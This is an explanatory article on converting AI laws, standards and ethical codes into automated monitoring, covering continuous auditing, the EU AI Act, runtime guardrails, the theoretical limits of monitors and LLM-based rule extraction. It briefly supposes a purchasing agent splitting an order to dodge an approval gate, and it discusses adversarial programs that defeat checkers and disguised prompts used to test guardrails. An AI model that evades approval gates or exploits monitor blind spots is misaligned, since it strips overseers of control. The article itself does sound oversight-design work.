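# Turning AI safety policies and ethical codes into automated, continuous monitoring

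## Written rules, running checks and the steps between them

Automated policy monitoring of AI turns the written requirements for an AI system into programs that test, while the system runs, whether it meets them. The requirements come from laws, management standards, company policies and ethical codes. The systems range from models that score loan applicants to chatbots and software agents, which take actions such as sending messages or editing files on a user's behalf. The practice borrows from financial auditing, where researchers built the first continuous auditing systems in the late 1980s, and from software engineering, where teams routinely monitor their programs as they run.

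Most of the difficulty lies in translating policies into a form that machines can use. Legislators and committees write for human readers, who fill gaps with judgement. In *Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Romanova (2024) points out that people can work with far looser wording than machines can. Romanova proposes that companies issue their policies in two versions, one for people and one for autonomous systems, with the second based on metrics available to the system. The proposal concerns AI systems that sit on company boards, an unusual case, but the two versions correspond to a distinction between requirements and rules that holds across the field. A requirement is one thing that a document says must, must not or should happen. A rule is the same requirement in a fixed, machine-readable form that specifies who it binds, when it applies and what counts as a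 breach. A check is the program or model that compares recorded behaviour with a rule and returns a verdict.

### Four kinds of document

Laws bind everyone within their scope and carry penalties. The main example is the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revised in July 2026. Since 2 December 2026, the revision has forbidden companies to market or use an AI system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. This ban is fairly concrete, but applying it still requires judgment. The maker of an image generator intended for other purposes breaks it only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the maker lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A program cannot determine whether safeguards are reasonable, though it can count how many such images get past a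 filter.

Management standards describe how an organisation should run itself. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out a management system for AI, and outside firms can certify a company against it. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and has no certification. One of its typical requirements is that an organisation monitor its AI system's behaviour in production. The requirement doesn't specify which behaviour to monitor, how often, or how much deviation to tolerate, so two organisations can both follow it and measure entirely different things.

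In company safety frameworks, the developers of the most capable models commit to safeguards that get stronger as a model's abilities grow. For example, a framework may require the company to put stronger deployment and security protections in place once a model crosses a set threshold of ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Recent models have crossed such thresholds and triggered those protections, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025).

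Ethical codes state values, usually without penalties or numbers. Romanova quotes a European Commission report on the ethics of driverless vehicles, which says autonomous systems must avoid "discriminatory service delivery". The phrase doesn't specify any groups, limit or method of measurement, so it is a good test of how far ethical codes can be turned into automated checks.

### Why a review before release is not enough

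Testing a system once before release is not enough. One reason, as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), explains, is that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Suppose a system breaks a rule once in 10,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs will show no breach about nine times out of ten, but at a million runs a day the system will break the rule about a hundred times daily.

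Systems and their surroundings also change. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, call the traditional audit a snapshot and note that a system that complies at one point may not comply later. This worry is greatest for models that keep learning. Many others stay fixed between updates, but the updates come quickly. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases of leading models at roughly 110 days, so an annual audit would miss two or three releases. Even a fixed model can get new users and be put to new tasks. Drift is the general name for changes in inputs or behaviour that make earlier tests a poor guide to the present.

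If a reviewer needed one minute per run, reading all of those million daily runs would take more than 2,000 people working eight hours without a break.

Early review is still useful. Minkkinen and colleagues observe that an audit can influence a system's design more during development than after launch, and Rao and colleagues treat monitoring as a complement to testing before release.

### Monitoring, continuous auditing and guardrails

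Monitoring means running checks on a system while it operates, usually by or for the people who run it. For example, if a driverless-taxi company adopts a rule against discriminatory service, the team that runs its dispatch software could calculate every night how long passengers waited in each district.

Continuous auditing is automated, ongoing assessment of a system and its controls against set norms, for an auditor independent of the operating team. The calculation may be the same, but someone outside the dispatch team now receives the result and can question how the team produced it. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, defines an audit by this independence and by standards fixed in advance. Some auditors are more independent than others. An internal audit department belongs to the company it examines but reports directly to the board. Minkkinen and colleagues expect continuous auditing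 of AI to suit such departments better than outside firms, because it requires constant access to the system. Outside auditors are more independent but usually see less of what happens inside the company.

A runtime guardrail acts during operation by allowing, blocking, delaying, rewriting or escalating an action. The taxi company's guardrail might stop the dispatch software from cancelling a booking when the only recorded reason is the pickup district. It has to act before the cancellation reaches the passenger, with the information available at that moment, and a mistake interferes with a legitimate action. It will also miss a pattern spread over a month of cancellations when each one seems legitimate on its own. Monitoring can find that pattern, but only after the passengers have been left waiting, so a company has reason to use both. The European Union lists both runtime guardrails on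 prompts and abuse detection among the possible safeguards against illegal intimate imagery.

### From telephone bills to AI systems

Mökander dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited statements. For well over a century afterwards, auditors examined each month or year of business after it had ended. Large computer systems made this harder because they processed transactions continuously and left no paper to inspect.

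Researchers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built an alternative for the company's internal auditors. A first paper, *Continuous Process Audit System*, appeared in October 1989. The better-known account is *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018), a reprint of a 1991 article. The system drew key measurements from large running systems into a workstation, where auditors could explore them interactively. The researchers applied it to a large billing system, where it checked the data for faults that pointed to failures in the controls or the underlying process. As Romanova recounts, they warned that software alone would not be enough and that managers and auditors would also have to change their behaviour.

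The method spread through finance. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018) cites a 2006 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers in which half of the responding firms used some form of continuous auditing, however limited, and most of the rest planned to. Software teams independently developed a similar practice. By 2008 they were building automated quality tests into the whole cycle of writing and releasing programs, and they later did the same for machine-learning models.

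Minkkinen and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2022. They defined continuous auditing of AI as a "(nearly) real-time electronic support system for auditors" that continuously and automatically tests an AI system against the norms and standards that apply to it. They deliberately left out the word "principles", reasoning that a principle must be turned into a norm or standard before anyone can audit it continuously. When they scored existing AI auditing tools and frameworks against six criteria from the older field of continuous auditing, few were directly suitable. This may be partly because billing is easier to audit. A program can recompute the correct total of a telephone bill from the call records and the tariff, but it can't check a chatbot's reply to a distressed customer that way.

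### What Article 72 of the AI Act requires

European lawmakers have since made a form of monitoring compulsory. Article 72 applies to providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market under their own name. Its opening paragraphs, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, require each provider to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. The data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system, or from other sources. The provider must base the monitoring on a written plan and include that plan in the AI system's technical documentation.

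In the terms used above, the article imposes a duty to monitor. It does not require automation, real-time results or an independent auditor, so a provider of a simple, lower-stakes system could probably comply through periodic manual reviews.

On a plain reading, Article 72 has applied since August 2026 but will have little practical force before December 2027. It falls under the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, which the July revision did not change. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, lists the duty as in force since that day for AI in certain regulated products. But the revision postponed the requirements against which providers are supposed to monitor, along with the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for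 AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) names employment, education and law enforcement among the sensitive uses. Systems already on the market before the relevant date stay outside the high-risk regime unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

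Lawmakers also dropped a plan for a binding template. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Union says it made the change so that each provider can fit the monitoring to its own organisation. However, two providers of similar systems may then measure different things, and a regulator will struggle to compare them.

### The working loop

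Turning a document into a running check takes six steps, and the last leads back to the first. Here is the taxi company's requirement at each step, with invented numbers.

1. Select requirements. The company decides that a machine can measure waiting times and cancellations, and leaves the question of whether its fares are fair to a committee.
2. Write rules or metrics. Engineers write that a breach occurs when a district's median wait over a week exceeds the citywide median by more than 25 percent, and they keep this rule as a versioned, executable file, a practice they call policy-as-code.
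3. Record evidence. The dispatch software adds every request, arrival and cancellation to its trace, the time-ordered record of a system's inputs, outputs and actions (for high-risk systems, the AI Act will make some logging compulsory).
4. Judge. A program compares the medians each night, while a language-model judge, a language model that receives the policy and a piece of behaviour and decides whether the behaviour broke the policy, reads the written reasons for cancellations.
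5. Respond. When one district exceeds the limit, a named manager receives an alert and has two days to send more cars there or explain the gap.
6. Audit and revise. An auditor from outside the dispatch team discovers that people in one district have given up booking altogether, which keeps the recorded waits short, so the company adds bookings per resident to its list of things to measure and goes through the steps again.

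## Deciding which requirements a machine can check

A taxi company can easily see that a program can measure waiting times and that people should decide whether fares are fair. A standard with dozens of clauses is harder to sort. Some clauses turn into checks almost word for word, while others need someone to first pick a number that the text leaves out. A few describe things that no program could confirm by watching a system, and better engineering can't change this because the obstacle is logical.

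### Why nobody can simply compile a standard

Management standards lack the exact definitions of a programming language, which let another program, a compiler, translate code into machine instructions. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, points out that ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework contain no list of the actions a software agent can take and no language for stating when each is allowed. A company can therefore satisfy such a standard while its agent operates without any meaningful control.

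Laws come closer to describing the system itself, but they often leave out the numbers. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "appropriate levels" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, wrote 43 pass-or-fail tests for the Act's technical requirements and had to decide what "appropriate" means for a system under attack. Their test requires the system to withstand a minimum share of simulated attacks:

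minimum share = max(floor, claimed share − tolerated drop)

The floor comes from a published benchmark, the claimed share from the provider's technical documentation, and the tolerated drop from whoever sets up the test. If a provider claims that its system withstands 95 percent of the attacks, the tolerated drop is 3 points and the floor is 90 percent, the system must withstand at least 92 percent. If the provider claims 85 percent, the system must still reach 90, because 82 percent would be below the floor.

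The Act supplies none of these numbers, so someone still has to judge what they should be. Paul and Nandy store each number with its source, which lets outsiders see that judgement and lets an assessor dispute it. On two company systems, the tests found all twelve problems that a manual audit had found. For one of them, a chatbot, the work took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those hours reviewing the failures that the tests had flagged.

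Paul and Nandy left out duties about how a company runs itself, such as quality management, and assumed that someone had already settled whether the system was high-risk. Compliance checkers that ask a company a short set of questions have roughly the opposite coverage. According to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), they handle classification better than Articles 9 to 15, because a few questions can't reliably establish what a company's datasets, logs and human oversight are like. So whether a machine can check a requirement depends partly on the information available to it.

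Some terms, such as "reasonable", "good faith" and "material", are deliberately vague to leave room for context and changing social norms, according to *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The paper recommends formalising only the law that can and should run as code. It classes tax, data protection and rules for operating machines as tractable, and constitutional interpretation as out of reach.

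### Koch's sorting method

Koch proposes sorting requirements before anyone writes code, and starts by separating four things that people often confuse. A governance objective is a goal, such as "the company spends money only with proper authorisation". A technical control is a mechanism that serves the goal, such as a login that gives access only to the purchasing system. Runtime guardrails, such as a gate that holds an order until a manager approves it, are one kind of technical control. Assurance evidence shows which controls exist and whether they worked, such as a signed log of approvals. A team that confuses these may take a complete log as proof that spending is under control, even if the gate it records has the wrong limit.

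Next, Koch rewrites each requirement as a tuple, a fixed sequence of seven fields: actor, action, resource, precondition, decision, evidence and owner. For the requirement that a purchasing agent may send purchase orders only to approved vendors, the actor is the agent, the action is creating a purchase order, and the resource is the vendor's record. The precondition is that the vendor appears on the approved list. The decision is to allow or deny the order, though other controls might escalate an action to a person, rewrite it or only log it. The evidence is a signed trace of the decision, and the owner is the procurement department.

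Filling in the fields helps test whether a machine can check a requirement. A team would get stuck on the precondition for "treat suppliers fairly", because nobody can state in advance exactly what makes an order fair.

Six criteria then help the team decide whether to enforce the requirement while the agent runs. Put as questions, they are:

- Must the team prevent the harm before the action runs, or can it assess the harm only afterwards?
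- Can a program see all the facts it needs before the action?
- Can someone write the policy as a crisp rule?
- How much social or ethical judgement does it take to apply the rule?
- Is a mistake hard to undo?
- Will the log show clearly what the control did and who was responsible?

Koch attaches no weights to the criteria, so teams have to balance them case by case. A requirement that meets them poorly should be handled in the system's design, in later audits or by a person rather than by automated checks. Koch makes human review the default for ambiguous and high-impact decisions.

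### The purchasing agent

Koch's worked example is an agent that searches vendor catalogues, compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. The company that runs it has five requirements.

| Requirement | Suitability for a runtime check | Where the control sits |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders | High | A restricted vendor directory, plus an ID check before each order |
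| Purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval | High | An approval gate that compares the amount with the limit |
| The agent may access only the systems it needs for procurement | High to medium | Narrow credentials, plus authorisation of specific tools and actions |
| Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable and contestable | Low | The design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions |
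| All actions that change something must be attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Logging during operation, storage and replay afterwards |

The vendor rule does well on all six criteria. The order contains the vendor's ID before it goes out, the vendor is either on the list or not, and a company may struggle to recover money from a fraudulent vendor. The approval rule is just as clear, since the program only compares the order's total with 5,000 (a figure Koch chose for illustration). A team would still have to decide what counts as one purchase. An agent could split an EUR 8,000 purchase into two orders of EUR 4,000 and need no approval for either, so the check should add up orders to the same vendor over, say, a week.

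The fairness requirement does badly on most of the criteria. A single ranking rarely shows whether it is fair. Unfairness may appear only across hundreds of rankings, and even then people could disagree about whether a small supplier with slow deliveries deserved its low position. The company can also correct a ranking later, so it loses less by waiting for an audit.

A program can check parts of the requirement, such as whether every ranking comes with an explanation and whether someone answered each supplier's complaint within 30 days. Statistical measures of fairness can support the audits. But a ranking could pass all of these checks and still be unfair.

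The company can meet most of the access requirement before the agent starts by giving it credentials only for purchasing systems, which security engineers call least privilege. This also makes the vendor rule easier to enforce, because an agent without access to email or the company's bank account has fewer ways around the check. For the replay requirement, the software must log each action as it happens so that people can reconstruct the sequence afterwards.

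Koch's paper is a design proposal with no empirical test. Koch did not try the method on a working agent or check whether two teams would sort the same requirements the same way. Koch also relied on public summaries of the ISO standards instead of working through the standards clause by clause.

There is some measured evidence on one criterion, whether a rule is crisp. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the written principles behind Anthropic's Claude models. They had five language-model judges decide whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the judges were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations, and for the rule on equality and fair treatment, the figure was more than 85 percent.

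Disagreement usually fell when the researchers told all five judges how to read a rule, for instance narrowly or according to its purpose. The judges were mid-sized open models from 2024 and 2025, so today's stronger models may agree more often. But judges that agree can still be wrong, and all five tended to read rules too broadly. A team could still use this method to screen draft rules cheaply, by giving each rule to several judges and rewriting it if they disagree.

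### Prohibitions and open-ended duties

Even a precise rule can be impossible to check. A monitor can never establish a breach of "every complaint eventually receives an answer", because the answer could still come later. A breach of "never pay an unapproved vendor", by contrast, happens at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo it. Computer scientists call the vendor rule a safety property, which means that whenever a system breaks it, some finite stretch of the trace proves the breach. The term has nothing to do with danger, so "never send invoices on a Sunday" is also a safety property.

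The complaints rule is a liveness property, so it requires something good to happen eventually. An answer could still come however long a complaint has waited, so no finite trace can prove a breach.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider concluded that monitors that watch a system step by step and halt it just before a violation can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has to intervene at a definite step, based only on what has happened so far, and safety properties are the only ones whose violations can always be detected that way.

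One of Schneider's examples is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file yet. Until then it allows everything, and afterwards it blocks every attempt to send. The hard part in practice is identifying every way the program could send a message, including obscure ones.

A monitor can prevent every breach of a prohibition by blocking everything, so a record without breaches is little evidence that the monitor works well unless its false positive rate is also low.

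Schneider found other policies that a monitor can't check from a single trace. Whether a program's output leaks a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. Discrimination against an individual is similar, because the trace of one refused loan doesn't show whether the bank would have accepted the same applicant with a different gender. Paul and Nandy test for this by sending a system the same request many times and changing only the user's apparent age, income, region or gender. A monitor that only observes ordinary traffic can't make this comparison.

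*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to AI agents that use tools such as email and payment services. A gate in front of the tools can enforce exactly the safety properties that it has the information and memory to track. It can cap the day's payments to each recipient by keeping a running total, which is also how the purchasing check would catch a split order. It can block every message after the user revokes the agent's access. A ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is also a safety property, but the gate can enforce it only as reliably as a fallible judge recognises personal information.

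Such a gate can't enforce a duty to confirm every payment eventually. It can't take back a payment that has gone out, and if it blocks a payment, it may stop one that the agent was about to confirm.

### What watching a program can prove

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a related limit on certifying programs in advance. In the paper's setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides whether each one may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and run tests with no time limit, but it must back every verdict with finite evidence that a machine can check.

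Suppose the requirement is a prohibition, "never open the safe". If a program breaks this rule, the gatekeeper can confirm it by running the program until it opens the safe, and the step number serves as evidence. Some compliant programs are easy to certify, such as one that contains no instruction for opening the safe. But no method can certify every compliant program without also certifying some that break the rule.

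The gatekeeper can't reliably confirm that a program has met or breached a duty such as "every customer eventually gets an answer". A program that has answered a million customers may ignore the next one, and a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer.

The proof for prohibitions relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given computation will ever finish. It goes as follows:

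1. Take any computation, and write a program that carries it out harmlessly and opens the safe only if the computation finishes.
2. This program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes.
3. Suppose the gatekeeper could eventually find evidence of safety for every safe program, and never for an unsafe one. Anyone could then start the computation and the search for evidence side by side. One of them would have to succeed, which would reveal whether the computation ever finishes.
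4. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no method can reveal this for every computation. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to itself and does the opposite, running forever if the method predicts that it will stop and stopping if the method predicts that it won't. The method would be wrong about that program, so the gatekeeper in step 3 can't exist.

Pérez-Acle gives an example of a program that nobody can currently certify. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would keep the safe closed in any realistic test, but certifying it would require proving the conjecture.

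A company with a clean trace can report that "we found no breach between 1 and 31 March" if the trace is complete and the check is accurate, but the trace doesn't support the undated claim that "this system complies".

The theorem applies only to a gatekeeper that must give the right verdict on every program in a general-purpose language, with no limit on how long the programs run. A gatekeeper that may reject some safe programs is much easier to build. In Linux, for example, a verifier checks small programs that extend the operating system's core and rejects any it can't prove safe. The gate on the purchasing agent is easier still, because it can check each order as it arrives and doesn't have to predict anything.

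### Adding a deadline

One reply to the theorem is that real programs don't run forever. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can run a program in isolation for the whole period and see what it does. Pérez-Acle agrees that this makes every requirement checkable, but proves that for some programs, a checker that never errs must do about as much work as running the program for the entire period.

The proof reuses Turing's trick. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict the checker gives early is wrong. Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, each with a program written to defeat it. Only the checker that ran the program for the full period answered correctly. The seven that failed included one that ran the program for half the period and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

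Shorter tests do much better on programs that weren't designed to fool them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. Tests of 128 steps or more caught all the unsafe programs, whatever the program's length.

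Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is more reassuring about accidents than about sabotage, since an attacker can deliberately write the rare program that waits. The figures come from tiny random programs, and Pérez-Acle warns against treating them as estimates for deployed agents.

People who write requirements can avoid much of the difficulty by how they word them. They can, for example, require a visible act at the start, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else. Once the trace contains the statement, the system has complied, and nothing it does later can change that.

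Another option is to add a deadline. A company that has stayed silent about an incident for two years has technically not broken the rule "incidents must be reported", because it could still report tomorrow. "Incidents must be reported within 72 hours" in effect prohibits letting 72 hours pass after an incident without a report. A program can check each incident within that time by comparing two timestamps. If no report arrives, the program must wait until the deadline to flag a violation, because the company could still comply until then.

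New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful AI models that takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets such a deadline. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident to a state office within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. With this trigger alone, a company could postpone the deadline by taking longer to make the determination.

The law therefore also starts the 72 hours when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This closes the loophole but again relies on a term that is hard to formalise. A program can count the hours, but a person will have to decide when the belief became reasonable and record that time. The length of the deadline is a separate policy choice, and California's 15 days for similar reports is just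 as easy to check.

A monitor can check a deadline like this but can't enforce it because, as Schneider pointed out, a monitor can halt a program but can't stop time. Halting an AI system also doesn't get the report written. Basin et al. (2012) later refined Schneider's theory by separating actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. For the 72-hour rule, the useful control is an alert well before the deadline, perhaps at hour 48, to a named person who can file the report.

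## Turning policy text into machine-readable rules

Once a team has chosen the requirements that a machine should check, experts can write the rules by hand, clause by clause, but they have to repeat the work whenever the text changes. Researchers now let language models write the first draft, which costs a few cents per rule. It is much harder to find out whether a draft means the same as the original text, and many published tests don't measure this.

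### From paragraphs to records

In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) describe a pipeline called Policy-to-Tests, which uses language models to read the policy text and ordinary code for the mechanical steps. They ran it on Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, the NIST framework, Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and the HIPAA Privacy Rule, the US regulation on health information.

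The pipeline first splits a document into chunks and gives each one an identifier, so that anyone can trace a finished rule back to its source. The researchers tried three chunk sizes and found that whole paragraphs worked best. Single sentences often lost qualifiers from neighbouring sentences. Overlapping windows of several sentences kept the qualifiers, but the model then wrote the same rule several times.

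The next step is clause mining, in which a filter searches for signs of an obligation, such as "must", "unless", a named actor, a number or a deadline. This saves money because the language model processes less text, but the filter misses obligations that lack the usual words or run across several bullet points.

A language model then reads each remaining passage and fills in a form with fixed fields for every obligation it finds. Another model call acts as a judge and looks for problems, such as a missing hazard, evidence that nobody could verify, or an exception that conflicts with the requirement. When it finds one, a repair call makes the smallest edit that fixes it. Users can also test how stable the result is by having the pipeline reword the clause slightly and extract the rule again.

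They can also have a logic solver look for contradictions between rules. Suppose a company must keep every chat log for 90 days, but must not keep health data once a customer asks for its deletion:

chat log → keep

health data and deletion request → not keep

If one rule requires a company to keep health data that a customer typed into a chat, and another requires the company to erase it when the customer asks, no action satisfies both. The solver finds this conflict, and a person decides which rule takes priority. But if the machine-readable version of one rule uses "keep" and the other uses "erase", the solver treats the terms as unrelated unless someone has defined them as opposites. The solver also can't detect that a rule misstates the law if the rule is consistent with the others.

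The pipeline then merges duplicates, first those with identical fields and then those with very similar meanings, which cut the four documents' 475 rules to 385. Next, a model marks each rule as testable or not, depending on whether a check could give an objective pass or fail, and lists the kinds of evidence that would settle the result. This standard is looser than Koch's, which requires that a program be able to decide while the agent runs.

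Finally, a model writes example prompts for testable rules about a system's inputs and outputs. Some prompts are harmless, and others are designed to provoke a violation.

### One clause as a finished rule

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, in its original 2024 wording, lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. It sets six conditions. Point (a) allows this use only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot be used to detect and correct the bias effectively. Point (f) requires the provider to record why the sensitive data was necessary and why other data would not have worked.

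Policy-to-Tests extracted a rule for each of these two points and then merged them. In the version below, the requirement follows Datla and colleagues' published wording, and the other values are illustrative.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Rule ID | AIA-10-5-01 |
| Source | EU AI Act, Article 10(5)(a) and (f), with the identifier of the paragraph |
| Actor | Provider of a high-risk AI system |
| Data domain | Special categories of personal data |
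| Context | Detecting and correcting bias |
| Hazard | Needless use of sensitive data |
| Conditions | The provider uses such data for this purpose |
| Exceptions | None |
| Requirement | Verify that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, and record why |
| Evidence | Records of processing activities |
| Severity | High |
| Testable | Yes |
| Reason | The records either contain the explanation or they don't |
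| Evidence signals | Repository check, signed statement |

The rule differs from the law, even though the form looks complete. Point (a) requires that no other data can do the job, while the rule requires the provider to look into this and write down the result. A provider with a neat but mistaken explanation would pass the check and still breach point (a). Datla and colleagues present the merge as a success because both drafts express one obligation, but it hides the difference between meeting the condition and documenting it.

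The article also permits a provider to use the data only if all six conditions hold, so passing this rule doesn't establish that the use was legal.

### How the rules compare with human ones

Human annotators turned clauses from the same documents into rules, and Datla and colleagues compared the two sets.

| Document | Rules | Testable | Testable from inputs and outputs | Clause finding (F1) | Similarity of contents |
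|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| NIST framework | 117 | 43.6% | 7 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 85.7% | 31 | 0.75 | 0.26 |

Of the 385 rules from these four documents, 239 (62 percent) are testable. The paper's total is 427 rules, 58.8 percent of them testable, because it includes 42 rules from a fifth source that is missing from the published table.

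HIPAA's share is probably so high because much of it states who may disclose what to whom. The model that tags rules classifies each one as written, so the AI Act's low share doesn't rule out automating the other two thirds of those articles. Paul and Nandy automated tests for the same eight articles by supplying the missing numbers.

Even for testable rules, a tester usually needs inside access. Only 45 of the 239 can be checked from a system's inputs and outputs alone, and none of those come from the AI Act. The others require logs, configuration files, data or signed statements.

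F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and 1 is a perfect score. By this measure the pipeline found clauses fairly well, but its score for the AI Act looks too high. The pipeline found only 55 percent of the clauses that annotators marked in the Act, which limits F1 to 0.71 at most, even with no false finds. The annotators also worked from passages that the pipeline had already selected, so obligations that its filter missed may not lower the score.

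The contents of the rules matched much less well. For each clause, the researchers compared the fields of the two versions, scored each field from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores. The results ranged from 0.24 to 0.30. Missed clauses may have counted as zeros, but if so, the clauses the pipeline found would still average only about 0.34 to 0.44.

According to the paper's abstract, the generated rules "closely match strong human baselines" at both the clause and rule level. The figures support this for finding clauses, but not for the rules' content.

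Low similarity doesn't prove that a rule is wrong, because people can write the same rule in several ways. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) translated 714 sentences about who may do what in a computer system into rules. Only 44.5 percent of the results exactly matched an annotator's version, but the researchers judged 95.7 percent faithful to the original sentence when they marked them without knowing which system had produced each one.

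This helps Policy-to-Tests only a little. Datla and colleagues had a language model score most of the fields by similarity of meaning, so different wording should have lowered the scores only slightly.

People also agree less about the details of a rule than about whether a passage contains one. Datla and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Annotators scored 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule and 0.76 on whether the rule was testable, but only 0.64 on the hazard and 0.63 on who the rule binds. Some of the pipeline's low scores may therefore be due to unclear law.

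Judging and repair helped modestly. With GPT-5 mini as the extractor, they raised the content score from 0.36 to 0.39, but merging duplicates brought it back to 0.36. With the older GPT-4o mini, they raised the overall score from 0.25 to 0.29, but the score for the most important field, the requirement itself, fell from 0.40 to 0.27.

Running the pipeline on the four documents cost about $20 in total, or roughly five cents per rule, and took between half an hour and three hours per document. At five to eight minutes per rule, experienced annotators would need 32 to 51 hours for the same 385 rules. The pipeline is cheap enough that a team can rerun it after every amendment and spend its money on review.

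### Three health-privacy rules in use

Datla and colleagues also tested whether extracted rules change how a system behaves. They used NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails to build three HIPAA rules into a guardrail on an assistant's output, then compared the assistant with an identical one that had no guardrail. The rules limit the use of health information to what HIPAA permits, prohibit the use of genetic information for underwriting insurance, and require disclosure of payments behind marketing.

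Both received 60 prompts. Twenty were harmless, 20 disguised a forbidden request, and 20 combined several requests. A language model then judged whether each reply broke a rule.

| Prompts | Violations without guardrail | Violations with guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2% | 0% |
| Disguised | 58% | 8% |
| Combined | 42% | 6% |
| All | 34% | 5% |

If each prompt counts once, chance alone could put the true rates for prompts like these anywhere from about 23 to 47 percent without the guardrail and 1 to 14 percent with it. The ranges don't overlap, so the guardrail very likely reduced violations. (A rate of 2 percent can't come from 20 prompts judged once, so the published rates presumably average several runs.)

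The test doesn't show that the pipeline translated HIPAA correctly. The judge used the same kind of rule description as the guardrail, so if the extraction had introduced an error, both could have repeated it and the score would still look good. The test also covered three rules chosen for high-risk themes, which gives little evidence about the other 74 HIPAA rules. The researchers report no false positive rate, so the guardrail may have blocked legitimate replies.

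### Rules as code

Policy-to-Tests produces only the completed form, which engineers still have to turn into executable code. For decisions about access and actions, they often use a policy engine. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, takes rules written in a language called Rego and a structured description of one case, such as a purchasing agent's request to pay vendor 907 EUR 3,000. It returns a decision, and the same inputs always produce the same decision.

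Open Policy Agent's *Principled Evolution (GOPAL & AICertify)* presents a library of Rego rules that companies can build on, covering the AI Act, the NIST framework and several sets of sector regulations. When a law changes, the library's maintainers publish a new version alongside the old one so that systems using the earlier rules keep working. They list every obligation in their coverage tables as implemented. But a rule engine evaluates only the facts it receives, so even a correct rule will return the wrong answer if a company's description of its system wrongly states that human oversight is in place.

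Language models can write code for such engines, and most of it runs. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) started with 485 access rules in ordinary English. Its pipeline set aside 96 as unclear and produced working Rego for 371 of the remaining 389. It then generated tests for each policy. The code passed 98.9 percent of the tests where it should refuse a request and 82.2 percent of those where it should allow one.

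The 98.9 percent is less impressive than it looks because the code refuses anything it doesn't explicitly allow, so an empty policy would score 100 percent. Only 305 of the original 485 statements became code that passed the tests for allowed requests. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute these failures mainly to faulty tests. Faulty tests can also hide errors, because the pipeline derives them from its own reading of each statement. If it misread "nurses" as "doctors", the code and the tests would both refer to doctors, and the code would pass.

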